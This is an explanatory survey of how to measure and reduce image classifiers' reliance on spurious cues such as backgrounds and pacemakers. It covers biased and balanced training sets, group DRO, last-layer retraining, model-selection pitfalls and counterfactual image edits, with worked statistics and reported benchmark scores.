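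Suppose the model trained at ρ = 0.95 scores 90% on aligned images and 60% on conflicting ones, while the reference model scores 88% and 80%. Using the background would not have helped the reference model during training, so its 8-point gap probably reflects a difference in how hard the images are. The correlation would then account for the remaining 22 points of the first model's 30-point gap.

The two training sets must be the same size because the amount of data affects the groups differently. Dharmasiri and colleagues trained classifiers on random subsets of Waterbirds, which keep roughly the original ρ. As the subsets shrank, average accuracy stayed high but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. If the reference set were smaller than the biased one, both its size and its ρ could therefore affect worst-group accuracy.

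When images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, the builder can use the same birds in the biased and balanced sets and change only the backgrounds. For Waterbirds, the balanced set would have 1,841 landbirds on each background and the 1,113 waterbirds split as evenly as possible. Both sets would then have the same class imbalance. Making all four groups the same size without changing the total would require about 2,400 waterbirds, more than twice as many as the training set has. It would also make the comparison unfair unless the biased set had equal classes too.

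The limit is stricter for ordinary photographs. The smallest of the four groups in CelebA's training set has 1,387 images, so a training set with equal groups can have at most 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 images, or 3.4% of the original. The biased set would then have to be cut to the same size.

### Pasted, selected and generated images

Pasting gives the builder the most control. The cue labels are certain, ρ can take any value, and the same bird can appear on both backgrounds. The masks are also useful for editing single images or testing segmentation. But the birds may not match their new scenes in lighting or scale. A loose mask can also include a rim of the original background. For a waterbird that rim is often water, so a trace of the cue could remain when the bird is pasted onto land.

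Selecting from existing photographs avoids these artefacts. Liang and Zou used Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 photographs in which annotators had tagged the objects and often the setting. For each class, they gathered the images that shared a tag, such as "cat with sink", and dropped sets that were too small. This left 12,868 sets across 410 classes, averaging about 200 images each. A researcher can build a biased training set by combining these sets in the desired proportions.

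One photograph can belong to several sets, as when a dog chasing a frisbee on grass counts under both "frisbee" and "grass". Liang and Zou therefore warn researchers to remove any training image that also occurs in the test set. Achara and colleagues, selecting from another collection, drop photographs that contain both a cat and a dog. But selection can't separate the cue from everything that naturally accompanies it. Outdoor photographs, for example, also differ from indoor ones in light and distance, which makes the reference set particularly useful here.

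Because selection is so flexible, datasets with the same name can differ. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) uses a MetaShift dataset with 2,276 training and 874 test images, compared with 1,700 and 576 in Liang and Zou's experiment. Dharmasiri and colleagues report that ranking their MetaShift training images at random finds the conflicting ones with an average precision of 30.4%. The average precision of a random ranking roughly equals the share of images being sought, so about 30% of the images were conflicting. The correlation is therefore much weaker than in any of Liang and Zou's three training sets. This may help explain why Bell and colleagues measured a K of only 0.18 on MetaShift, if their version was similar.

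Generated images offer control without cutting and pasting. *Spawrious* has 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. Its creators made them with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, by filling in a prompt template with the breed, location, fur colour, pose and time of day. A second model then captioned each picture, and the creators discarded pictures whose captions lacked important keywords such as "dog".

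In the simpler *Spawrious* tasks, each breed has its own background. In one task, 97% of the bulldog pictures in one part of the training data and 87% in another show the dogs in the jungle, and the rest show them on a beach. The test set shows all bulldogs on mountains, where most dachshunds appeared in training. In the other tasks, the correlation links pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. For example, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and snow in training, while labradors and corgis appear only on mountains and in deserts. The test set swaps the pairs of backgrounds. Such a training set has ρ = 1, even though no single background identifies a breed.

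These test sets contain only conflicting combinations, so a researcher has to evaluate aligned ones on a separate, ordinary test set, where all the methods in the paper scored 98–99%.

*Spawrious* also chose its final combinations of breeds and backgrounds partly by how badly a standard classifier did on them. This is reasonable for a benchmark that has to be difficult, but it makes the low scores unsuitable for estimating how often such correlations cause failures in general.

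The caption filter seems to have removed nearly all pictures without a dog. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that in less than 0.1% of the dataset, a segmentation tool failed to find a dog. Neither check confirms that a dog is the breed named in the prompt. The pictures have no separate layers for the dog and the background, so *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of cue removal, had to create masks using two segmentation models, and accepted a mask only when the models agreed.

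New combinations of class and background are easy to generate. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) adapted the *Spawrious* generator to make a dataset with two classes, companion dogs and working dogs. In training, 90% of the companion dogs appear on snow and 90% of the working dogs in the jungle. The validation and test sets contain all four combinations of class and background.

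### How many test images each group needs

The score for a group is an estimate from a limited number of images. If a model's true accuracy on a group is p and the test has n independent images from it, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At an accuracy of 60%, this gives:

| Test group | Images | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water (Waterbirds) | 2,255 | ±2.0 |
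| Waterbirds on land (Waterbirds) | 642 | ±3.8 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 180 | ±7.2 |
| A small group | 50 | ±13.6 |

With 50 images, a score of 60% is consistent with a true accuracy from about 46% to 74%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. A margin of ±5 points at 60% accuracy requires about 370 images in the group, however large the rest of the test set is.

The gap between two groups' scores is less certain than either score. If a model scores 90% on one group and 60% on another, the margin of error on the 30-point gap is about ±4 points with 642 images in each group and ±16 points with 50 in each.

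If Liang and Zou divided their 576 test images equally among the four groups, each group had 144. The difference between their worst-group accuracies of 71.5% and 70.1% is then only two images, but the drop to 56.2% is too large to be explained by the choice of test images alone.

These margins also leave out the variation between models trained with different random seeds, which a larger test set does nothing to reduce.

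## Training the models and scoring them group by group

A researcher trains one network on the biased set and another, with the same architecture and settings, on the balanced set. Most of the experiments below fine-tune a ResNet-50, meaning they start with a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and continue training it on the new task.

### From predictions to scores

Accuracy on a group g is the share of its test images that the model f classifies correctly:

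$$\text{acc}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where n_g is the number of test images in the group and the bracketed term is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, write worst-group accuracy as the lowest of these figures:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \, \text{acc}_g.$$

The *aligned–conflicting gap* compares the two groups within each class. With two classes it is

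$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left(\text{acc}_{y,\,\text{aligned}} - \text{acc}_{y,\,\text{conflicting}}\right).$$

Papers also report an average, but on a balanced test set a plain average doesn't show what an ordinary held-out test would have found. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set:

$$\text{reweighted average} = \sum_g \frac{n_g^{\text{train}}}{n^{\text{train}}}\,\text{acc}_g.$$

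Suppose a model trained on Waterbirds has the following accuracies, which are invented for illustration:

| Group | Share of training set | Accuracy | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 72.95% | 99.5% | 72.59 |
| Landbirds on water | 3.84% | 85.0% | 3.26 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.17% | 60.0% | 0.70 |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.04% | 96.0% | 21.16 |

The reweighted average is 97.7%, although the model gets two in five waterbirds on land wrong. If it got all of them wrong, the average would still be 97.0%. Without the reweighting, the same predictions give an average of 89.1% over the balanced test images. Two papers can therefore report very different averages for equally good models.

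The gap is 14.5 points for landbirds and 36 for waterbirds, or about 25 on average. It is useful alongside worst-group accuracy, which is low whenever any group does badly, even an aligned group whose birds are hard to recognise. But a model that does badly on every group can also have a small gap. Reporting all four group accuracies avoids both problems and lets readers compute whichever summary they want.

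### A perfect fit to the rare groups

The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained until it fitted every Waterbirds image was a ResNet-50, fine-tuned for 300 epochs (passes through the training set). They trained another on CelebA for 50 epochs, with a similar result:

| Dataset | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
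| CelebA | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |

The network classified almost every training image in CelebA's worst group correctly, but it got fewer than half of the new images from that group right. Like the Waterbirds network, it may have memorised the training images that didn't fit the cue.

### Minimising the largest group loss

The average loss that standard training minimises is a weighted sum of the groups' losses:

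$$\min_\theta \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\theta).$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, L_g is the average loss on group g and α_g is the group's share of the training set. For waterbirds on land, α_g is only 1.2%, so a large loss on them barely affects the total.

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, prepares for any mix of the same groups. If q_g is the share of group g in some future test set, the method minimises the loss under the least favourable shares:

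$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta).$$

For a given network, the sum is a weighted average of the group losses. It can't exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when that group makes up the whole test set. The problem therefore simplifies to

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

Taking the maximum directly makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight q_g for each group. At each training step, the algorithm draws an image, multiplies its group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the image's loss, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then adjusts the network's parameters in proportion to that group's weight. Training takes less than 5% longer than usual. The method requires a cue label for every training image, but the finished network classifies new images without one.

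The method has little to work with once a network fits its training set. Losses are never negative, so the average loss is at least α_g L_g for every group, and therefore

$$L_g \le \frac{\text{average loss}}{\alpha_g}.$$

For waterbirds on land, 1/α_g is about 86, so if the average training loss is 0.0001, the loss on that group is at most 0.0086. If the average loss is exactly zero, every group's loss is also zero, so the same network minimises both objectives.

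On CelebA, group DRO with default settings scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as standard training. On Waterbirds it scored 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for standard training. Both methods can reach zero training loss, but many different networks fit every training image, and group DRO may arrive at a better one.

### Keeping the network from fitting everything

Sagawa and colleagues then kept the networks from fitting every training image, in two ways. One was a stronger penalty on large parameters. Training normally adds a term λ‖θ‖² to the loss, with λ = 0.0001 by default for this network. They raised λ to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other was early stopping, which here meant training for a single epoch. The table gives average and worst-group test accuracy, in per cent:

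| Dataset and settings | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, default | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 / 21.3 | 96.6 / 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, one epoch | 93.8 / 6.7 | 93.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA, default | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 / 37.8 | 93.5 / 86.7 |
| CelebA, one epoch | 94.6 / 25.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 |

When a network can't fit every training image, the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the network trained the standard way classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, while the one trained with group DRO classified 97.5% correctly. Both networks now did about as well on new images as on training images, so the difference carried over to the test set.

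With group DRO and the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. The researchers therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is now the number of training images in the group and C is a constant they tuned. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. When they set C too high, accuracy rose on the small groups but fell on landbirds on land.

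Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that group DRO assumes a group's training images represent the group, which is doubtful for a group of 56 photographs. Their version of group DRO also trains the model to handle shifts within each group, and allows for larger shifts in smaller groups.

Group DRO can retain most of its benefit when cue labels are imprecise. Sagawa and colleagues replaced CelebA's "male" label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO with the strong penalty scored 78.9% on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% using the correct labels and 37.8% for standard training.

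### One dataset, many scores

For anyone using the test as a measurement, the most important figure in the table may be the 6.7% for standard training after one epoch. The network that scored 60.0% used the same dataset, architecture and objective.

The class imbalance in Waterbirds can't explain such a low score by itself. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, the network recognised almost none of them. But to average 93.8%, it must have recognised about 77% of waterbirds on water, or more if it got any landbirds wrong.

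Smaller changes to training can also affect worst-group accuracy. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tried eight combinations of ordinary settings for standard training on Waterbirds. Average accuracy ranged from 94.4% to 98.1%, while worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%. The run with 24.1% worst-group accuracy used random cropping and mirroring of the training images, and an otherwise identical run without them scored 66.4%.

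Even that comparison may be unreliable. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a model with the same settings as the 24.1% run, but on a rebuilt copy of the dataset and for half as many epochs, and it scored 73.8%. Worst-group accuracy also had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across repeated runs of their main recipe.

A worst-group score therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the dataset. "ResNet-50 scores 60% on Waterbirds" is incomplete without the number of epochs, the penalty, the learning rate and the cropping. If the balanced reference network is trained with a different recipe from the biased network, a difference between their scores could come from the recipe instead of the correlation.

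### Retraining only the last layer

A poor worst-group score could mean that the network never learned to recognise the birds, or that it recognises them but gives the background more weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found a simple way to distinguish between these. Most of a ResNet-50 converts an image into 2,048 numbers, its *features*. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to produce a score for each class. They changed only this layer:

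1. Train the whole network in the standard way on the biased training set.
2. Discard the last layer and run the validation images through the rest of the network to obtain their features.
3. Keep every validation image from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each other group. On Waterbirds this gives 4 × 133 = 532 images.
4. Fit a new last layer to those features by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
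5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws and average the weights.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The reweighted average fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, because the new layer relies less on a cue that is usually right in the training mix. The features were the same before and after, so they must already have contained enough information to recognise the birds.

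Another experiment supports this without retraining anything. The researchers trained networks at three correlation strengths and tested each on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same birds against plain grey:

| Training ρ | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 0.95 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 1.0 | 38.4% | 94.0% |

At ρ = 1.0, the training data contained no birds on the wrong background. When the background was removed, the network trained on this data recognised birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data.

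A network can encode the core features and still decide by the cue, and the way it combines the two helps to explain why. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for a class on a full image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a duck adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network predicts "landbird", but without the forest the score would be 2 and the prediction would be right.

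The networks can use either the background or the bird as a shortcut. When the researchers reversed the task, so that the background was the label and the bird was the cue, the network trained at ρ = 1.0 scored only 36.1% on its worst group because it relied on the birds.

However, the source of the knowledge of birds is less clear. Fitting a last layer to the features of an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds gave 88.7%. A network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained from scratch on Waterbirds scored 6.9% on the worst group, and retraining its last layer raised this only to 53.9%. Much of the ability to recognise birds therefore came from ImageNet, and the 4,795 Waterbirds images were too few to replace it. CelebA is better evidence that biased training itself can teach core features, because retraining the last layer of a network trained from scratch on it raised worst-group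 accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%.

The core features can also be missing. The researchers stacked pairs of small pictures, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the cue and a car or truck below as the label. At ρ = 1.0, retraining the last layer worked about as well as it did for a network trained only on the digits, which reached just 61.4%. At ρ = 0.99, retraining recovered nearly all the accuracy possible on the vehicles.

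### Choosing which model to report

The model version that developers choose using validation images depends heavily on which score they compare. Among the group DRO networks for CelebA in the table above, the one with default settings has the highest average accuracy, 94.7%, but only 41.1% on the worst group. The one trained for a single epoch has the lowest average, 91.8%, and the highest worst-group accuracy, 88.3%. These are test scores, but a developer who chose by average accuracy on similar validation images would probably pick the network that misclassifies most images in the rare group.

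Sagawa and colleagues repeated their comparison over a larger grid of settings and chose each model by its worst-group accuracy on validation images. They included a simpler method that trains on each group equally often. Average and worst-group accuracy, in per cent, were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.0 / 63.7 | 94.9 / 47.8 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 95.1 / 88.0 | 92.9 / 83.3 |
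| Group DRO | 93.5 / 91.4 | 92.9 / 88.9 |

Better selection raised standard training's scores only a few points above the original 60.0% and 41.1%, because none of the available versions did well. It helped more with group DRO, which had scored 76.9% and 41.1% with default settings.

Choosing a model by worst-group accuracy requires cue labels for the validation images. Kirichenko and colleagues note that almost every method in this field relies on such labels, including many that are promoted as training without them. They argue that anyone who has these labels should also use them to train the model. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Fine-tuning a network pretrained on ImageNet on only a balanced part of the validation set gave worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA.

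The right rule for selecting a model depends on what the test is for. To find out whether ordinary development would produce a model with a shortcut, a researcher should choose by average accuracy on validation images with the same mix as the training set, as a developer unaware of the cue would. To compare remedies, a researcher can reasonably choose by worst-group accuracy, as long as every method gets the same labels and a similar number of attempts. The test images should not influence the choice in either case.

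### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use the same benchmarks. The table below gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with Waterbirds first and CelebA second. The figures for Sagawa and colleagues come from their larger grid.

| Source | Standard training | Group DRO | Source's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7 / 47.8 | 91.4 / 88.9 | Group DRO |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9 / 46.9 | 91.4 / 88.9 | 92.9 / 88.3 |
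| Li and colleagues | 72.6 / 47.2 | 91.4 / 88.9 | 91.1 / 84.3 |

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists 69.1% and 62.6% for standard training, 78.6% and 89.0% for group DRO, and 91.2% and 91.4% for its own method. On Waterbirds, this method and that of Li and colleagues have almost the same score. But Park and colleagues' method is 12.6 points better than the group DRO figure in their paper, while Li and colleagues' method is slightly worse than the one in theirs, because the two papers took their group DRO figures from different earlier work. Park and colleagues also give an average of 84.1% for standard training on Waterbirds, compared with 97–98% in the other papers, probably because their average is not reweighted by the training proportions.

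Papers also disagree about which methods need cue labels. Kirichenko and colleagues list *Just Train Twice* as using them for validation, whereas Li and colleagues list the same method, with the same scores, as using none. Li and colleagues' own method uses no cue labels. It looks for training examples whose features lie far from the rest of their class, treats them as the conflicting group and corrects the features accordingly. But it learns this correction from Waterbirds' balanced validation images, which a developer with only biased data would not have.

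The problem also occurs in models other than ResNet-50 and in images other than birds and faces. Li and colleagues report that a small vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, scored 67.1% on the worst Waterbirds group and 89.1% after they applied their method. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, standard training averaged 89.8% but scored 31.2% on the worst group. Their method raised the worst-group score to 70.2% but lowered the average to 81.9%.

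Waterbirds at ρ = 0.95 leaves little room for improvement. The best methods score 91–93% on the worst group, about the same as the network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on balanced data (91.9%). The remaining errors may therefore come more from birds that are hard to recognise than from the correlation.

Training at ρ = 1.0 is much harder. In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) report that a standard ResNet-50 trained this way scored 98.7% on birds in their usual surroundings and 41.7% on birds in the opposite ones. Their method uses masks of the birds during training to penalise the network whenever the background contributes to its decision. With this method, a version of the network that produces finer maps of those contributions scored 94.4% and 79.1%, respectively.

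A more obvious remedy, blanking out the background in every training image, reached only 64.4% on the opposite surroundings in the same comparison. A network trained this way has no opportunity to learn to ignore backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that a network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5% on the worst group when the test images also had grey backgrounds, but 75.2% when they had ordinary ones.

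## Changing the cue inside a single image

Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of Waterbirds images with plain grey and left the birds unchanged. The edited-pair test extends this to any cue by changing only the cue in an image and comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit. For example, a duck on a lake might become the same duck in a forest. Many papers call the edited copy a counterfactual image.

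Let x_i be an original image, x_i′ its edited copy and n the number of pairs. The *share of predictions that change* is

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) \neq f(x_i')].$$

If s(x) is the probability that the model assigns to a chosen class, such as "waterbird", the *mean change in score* is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(s(x_i') - s(x_i)\right).$$

Both are zero for a counterfactually invariant model, but otherwise they can differ considerably. A move from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the prediction but hardly affects the score, while a move from 0.99 to 0.55 lowers the score a lot without changing the prediction. Increases and decreases in the score also cancel out in D, so researchers should compute it separately for each direction of the edit, such as water to land. Some papers instead report the mean absolute change, which ignores the sign.

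Neither measure requires correct labels. With labels, a researcher can also count how many predictions change from right to wrong and how many change from wrong to right. A change in accuracy reflects only the difference between these two counts.

### What pairing controls for

Different groups usually contain different photographs, so one group may be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the cue. In an edited pair, both images show the same duck, so its size or species can't explain a change in the prediction.

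*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios et al., 2024) makes the same point about chest X-rays. If a model does worse when a pacemaker no longer accompanies the disease, it may be relying on the pacemaker. But if X-rays with pacemakers also tend to have text markers, we can't tell from the group scores which of the two the model uses. Removing only the pacemaker from an image lets us test whether the model relies on it.

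The test also works on a model that someone else trained on unknown data. It requires only suitable images and access to the model's outputs, not a particular ρ or a second training run. One can also score such a model by group, but the result is harder to interpret. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports that CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, scored 31.5% on the worst Waterbirds group without training on the dataset. Its overall accuracy was only 60.0%, so it may have had trouble with the category "waterbird" as well as with the backgrounds.

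### Eight versions of the same photographs

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) edited images to separate the effect of the background from the effect of the editing itself. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, including dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images per class. They then made seven altered versions of the dataset, some by removing the rectangular area that annotators had marked around the object, and others by using GrabCut, which automatically traces an object's outline.

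The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three ResNet-50 networks. One was trained on ordinary images, another on about four times as many, and the third on objects that the researchers pasted onto random backgrounds. Guessing would give 11.1%.

| Test images | Ordinary | Ordinary, larger set | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0 | 96.3 | 73.2 |
| Object on another background from its own class | 73.8 | 89.9 | 71.3 |
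| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6 | 75.6 | 71.5 |
| Object on a background from the next class in the list | 48.8 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Object on black | 63.2 | 84.1 | 74.9 |
| Background, object's outline filled with black | 42.2 | 55.8 | 26.7 |
| Background, rectangle filled with black | 32.9 | 34.0 | 15.3 |
| Background, rectangle filled with more background | 40.5 | 43.6 | 14.6 |

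Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on the background as the difference between the second and third rows, which they call the background gap. Both rows use cut-and-pasted objects, so rough edges affect both. The gap is 20.2 points for the network with ordinary training, 14.3 for the one with the larger training set and −0.2 for the one trained on random backgrounds.

Comparing accuracy on random backgrounds with accuracy on the original photographs would have been misleading, because some of the drop can occur even when the new background comes from the right class. The network with the larger training set lost 20.7 points when its test objects moved to random backgrounds, and a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet lost almost as much, falling from 96.2% to 76.3%. But the ImageNet network scored only 82.3% with backgrounds from the right class. Switching from those to random backgrounds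 therefore lowered its accuracy by 6.0 points, less than half the drop for the other network.

It is unclear why ImageNet training reduced the gap. Xiao and colleagues found that training on more, narrower classes lowered it by only 2.3 points. Adding training images made no noticeable difference.

The versions without an object also retain information about it. Blacking out the object's exact outline preserves its shape, and even a blacked-out rectangle shows its size and proportions. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the images with missing rectangles, twice the accuracy of random guessing. The researchers chose not to fill the holes with a neural network because it might have learned to put an insect on a flower, which would restore the class they had removed.

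They also estimated, image by image, that the network with ordinary training needed the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. This probably overstates the background's effect, because it counts every image that the network classified correctly in its original form but incorrectly on a random background, and some of those errors come from the cutting and pasting. Accuracy fell by 32.4 points between those two versions, but it fell by 12.2 points even when the new background came from the correct class.

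Another widely quoted figure is that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the model predict the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, found by searching through many backgrounds. Even the most misleading insect background fooled the model on only about half of the objects from other classes.

### Background swaps in 2026

Even among backgrounds from the wrong class, the choice of background matters. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto 260 backgrounds, making 953,862 images. For each background, they ranked the object classes by their distance from the class of the original object. Two classes were close if ten trained classifiers used similar last-layer weights for them.

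Thirty-five existing models, tested without retraining, were on average 14.46 points less accurate for the 25 most distant classes than for the 25 nearest. Adjusting for the object's size and position, the background and the individual cut-out reduced the difference to 9.93 points.

Pairing matters because some objects are harder to recognise than others. Adjusting for position, size and background hardly changed the estimated effect of distance. When the regression also compared each cut-out with itself on other backgrounds, the estimate fell to about two-thirds of its original size, because this removed the differences in difficulty between objects.

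The decline appeared in every model, but on some backgrounds, more often man-made than natural, accuracy rose with distance. The result also depends on how distance is defined, since rankings based on the meanings of class names produced different curves. A single figure for "accuracy after a background swap" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper describes the replacement backgrounds.

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, tested an ordinary ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. It scored 70.2% on ImageNet and 57.2% after they pasted each object onto one of ten scenes, such as a forest, a beach or a city. They don't report results for swapping in a background from the same class, so it's unclear how much of the 13-point drop comes from the pasting itself rather than the new scene. In Xiao and colleagues'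 easier nine-class task, a same-class swap alone lowered the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50's accuracy by 13.9 points.

### Removing a pacemaker with a diffusion model

Cutting and pasting works for backgrounds but not for a pacemaker, which overlaps the anatomy around it. Weng and colleagues' method, FastDiME, uses a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can generate new ones by doing so repeatedly. The edit works as follows:

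1. Train a diffusion model on the X-rays and a separate classifier to detect pacemakers.
2. Add a moderate amount of noise to the X-ray.
3. Estimate what the current noisy image would look like without the noise.
4. Run the pacemaker classifier on this estimate and calculate which changes would make it more confident that there is no pacemaker. Add a penalty for departing from the original X-ray.
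5. Remove a little of the noise while shifting the image in the direction found in step 4.
6. In the second half of the process, mark the pixels where the estimate clearly differs from the original, and return the rest of the image to the original at the current noise level.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until no noise remains.

Step 3 uses the formula for adding noise. At noise level t, the noisy image is

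$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where x_0 is the clean image, ε is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from near 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The diffusion model supplies an estimate of the noise, ε̄, and solving for the clean image gives

$$\bar{x} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\bar\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

An earlier method, DiME, generated a complete clean image at every step instead. Editing 1,000 face photographs took about 12 hours with DiME and 46 minutes with FastDiME.

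The pacemaker classifier has to be separate from the disease classifier under test. If the disease classifier guided the edit, the edit would alter whatever changes that model's prediction, which might be unrelated to the pacemaker. For the medical datasets, Weng and colleagues also trained the cue classifier only on patients with the disease, so that it would not learn to treat signs of disease as signs of the cue.

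To check that the test detects shortcuts, they trained disease classifiers at three correlation strengths and edited the cue in balanced test images. They did the same for skin lesions and faces. The table gives the mean absolute change in the predicted probability:

| Task and cue | ρ = 1.0 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
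| Malignant skin lesion, ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change grows with ρ in every row, as expected if the models rely more on the cue, but it isn't zero even at ρ = 0.5. For pacemakers, the signed changes at ρ = 0.5 were only 0.01 and 0.02 in size, so most of the 0.12 change consists of rises and falls that cancel out. At ρ = 1.0, removing a pacemaker changed the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by 0.40 on average, and adding one changed it by 0.26 in the opposite direction.

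Changes of similar size can therefore mean different things for different cues. A change of 0.13 indicates a shortcut when the cue is a chest drain, while 0.12 is the baseline for pacemakers. A researcher who can't train a balanced model for comparison needs another way to estimate this baseline.

The result for chest drains at ρ = 1.0 also looks too low. That model's AUC fell from 0.98 on images with the training correlation to 0.65 on balanced ones, so it must have relied heavily on the drain or something that accompanies it. The edits may not have removed the drains completely, since they changed the cue classifier's confidence by only 0.22 on average, compared with 0.76 for pacemakers. A small change in a model's prediction is weak evidence against a shortcut unless the edit clearly changed the cue.

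### Changing the network's activations

Some cues have no particular location in the image. For example, the hospital that scanned a patient's brain may affect contrast and noise throughout the scan. In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) therefore removed the cue not from the pixels but from the network's activations, the numbers it computes from an image.

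The researchers used brain scans of 835 people from nine sites, 426 with Parkinson's disease and 409 without. After training a classifier to detect the disease, they trained a generative model of how the site and the patient's sex affect the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer. They used this model to estimate what the activations would have been without the influence of one of these attributes, then measured how well the classifier detected the disease.

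Removing the site lowered the AUC from 0.74 to 0.65, while removing sex changed it by only 0.004. Vigneshwaran and colleagues conclude that the classifier used the site, but not the patient's sex, as a shortcut.

This approach leaves no traces in the image, but inspecting the edited activations can't show whether only the site has changed. If the generative model also removed some information about the disease, the AUC would fall for that reason too. The same procedure did little harm when applied to sex, which is somewhat reassuring. But distinguishing nine sites may require larger changes to the activations than distinguishing two sexes, so the result for sex doesn't rule out a loss of disease information.

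### Traces of the edit

The main objection to the edited-pair test is that a model may respond to the editing instead of the cue. Editing can leave hard edges around cut-outs or unusual textures in generated regions. Such traces can matter even when they aren't visible. For example, the networks that Stojnić and colleagues trained picked up compression settings that people rarely notice.

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) shows that standard inpainting, in which a generative model fills in a masked region, changes pixels across the whole image. Copying the original pixels back outside the mask confines the difference to the intended region. Checking the result by eye is unreliable, since 153 participants recognised only 63.8% of ordinary inpainted images as edited, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

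A better control is a *sham edit*, which uses the same tool on an area of the same size but leaves the cue as it was. For a pacemaker, this could mean regenerating the same region with a pacemaker still in it. *Inference Dynamics* tested image classifiers with sham edits of this kind and with changes to random regions, and neither reproduced the effect of removing the cue.

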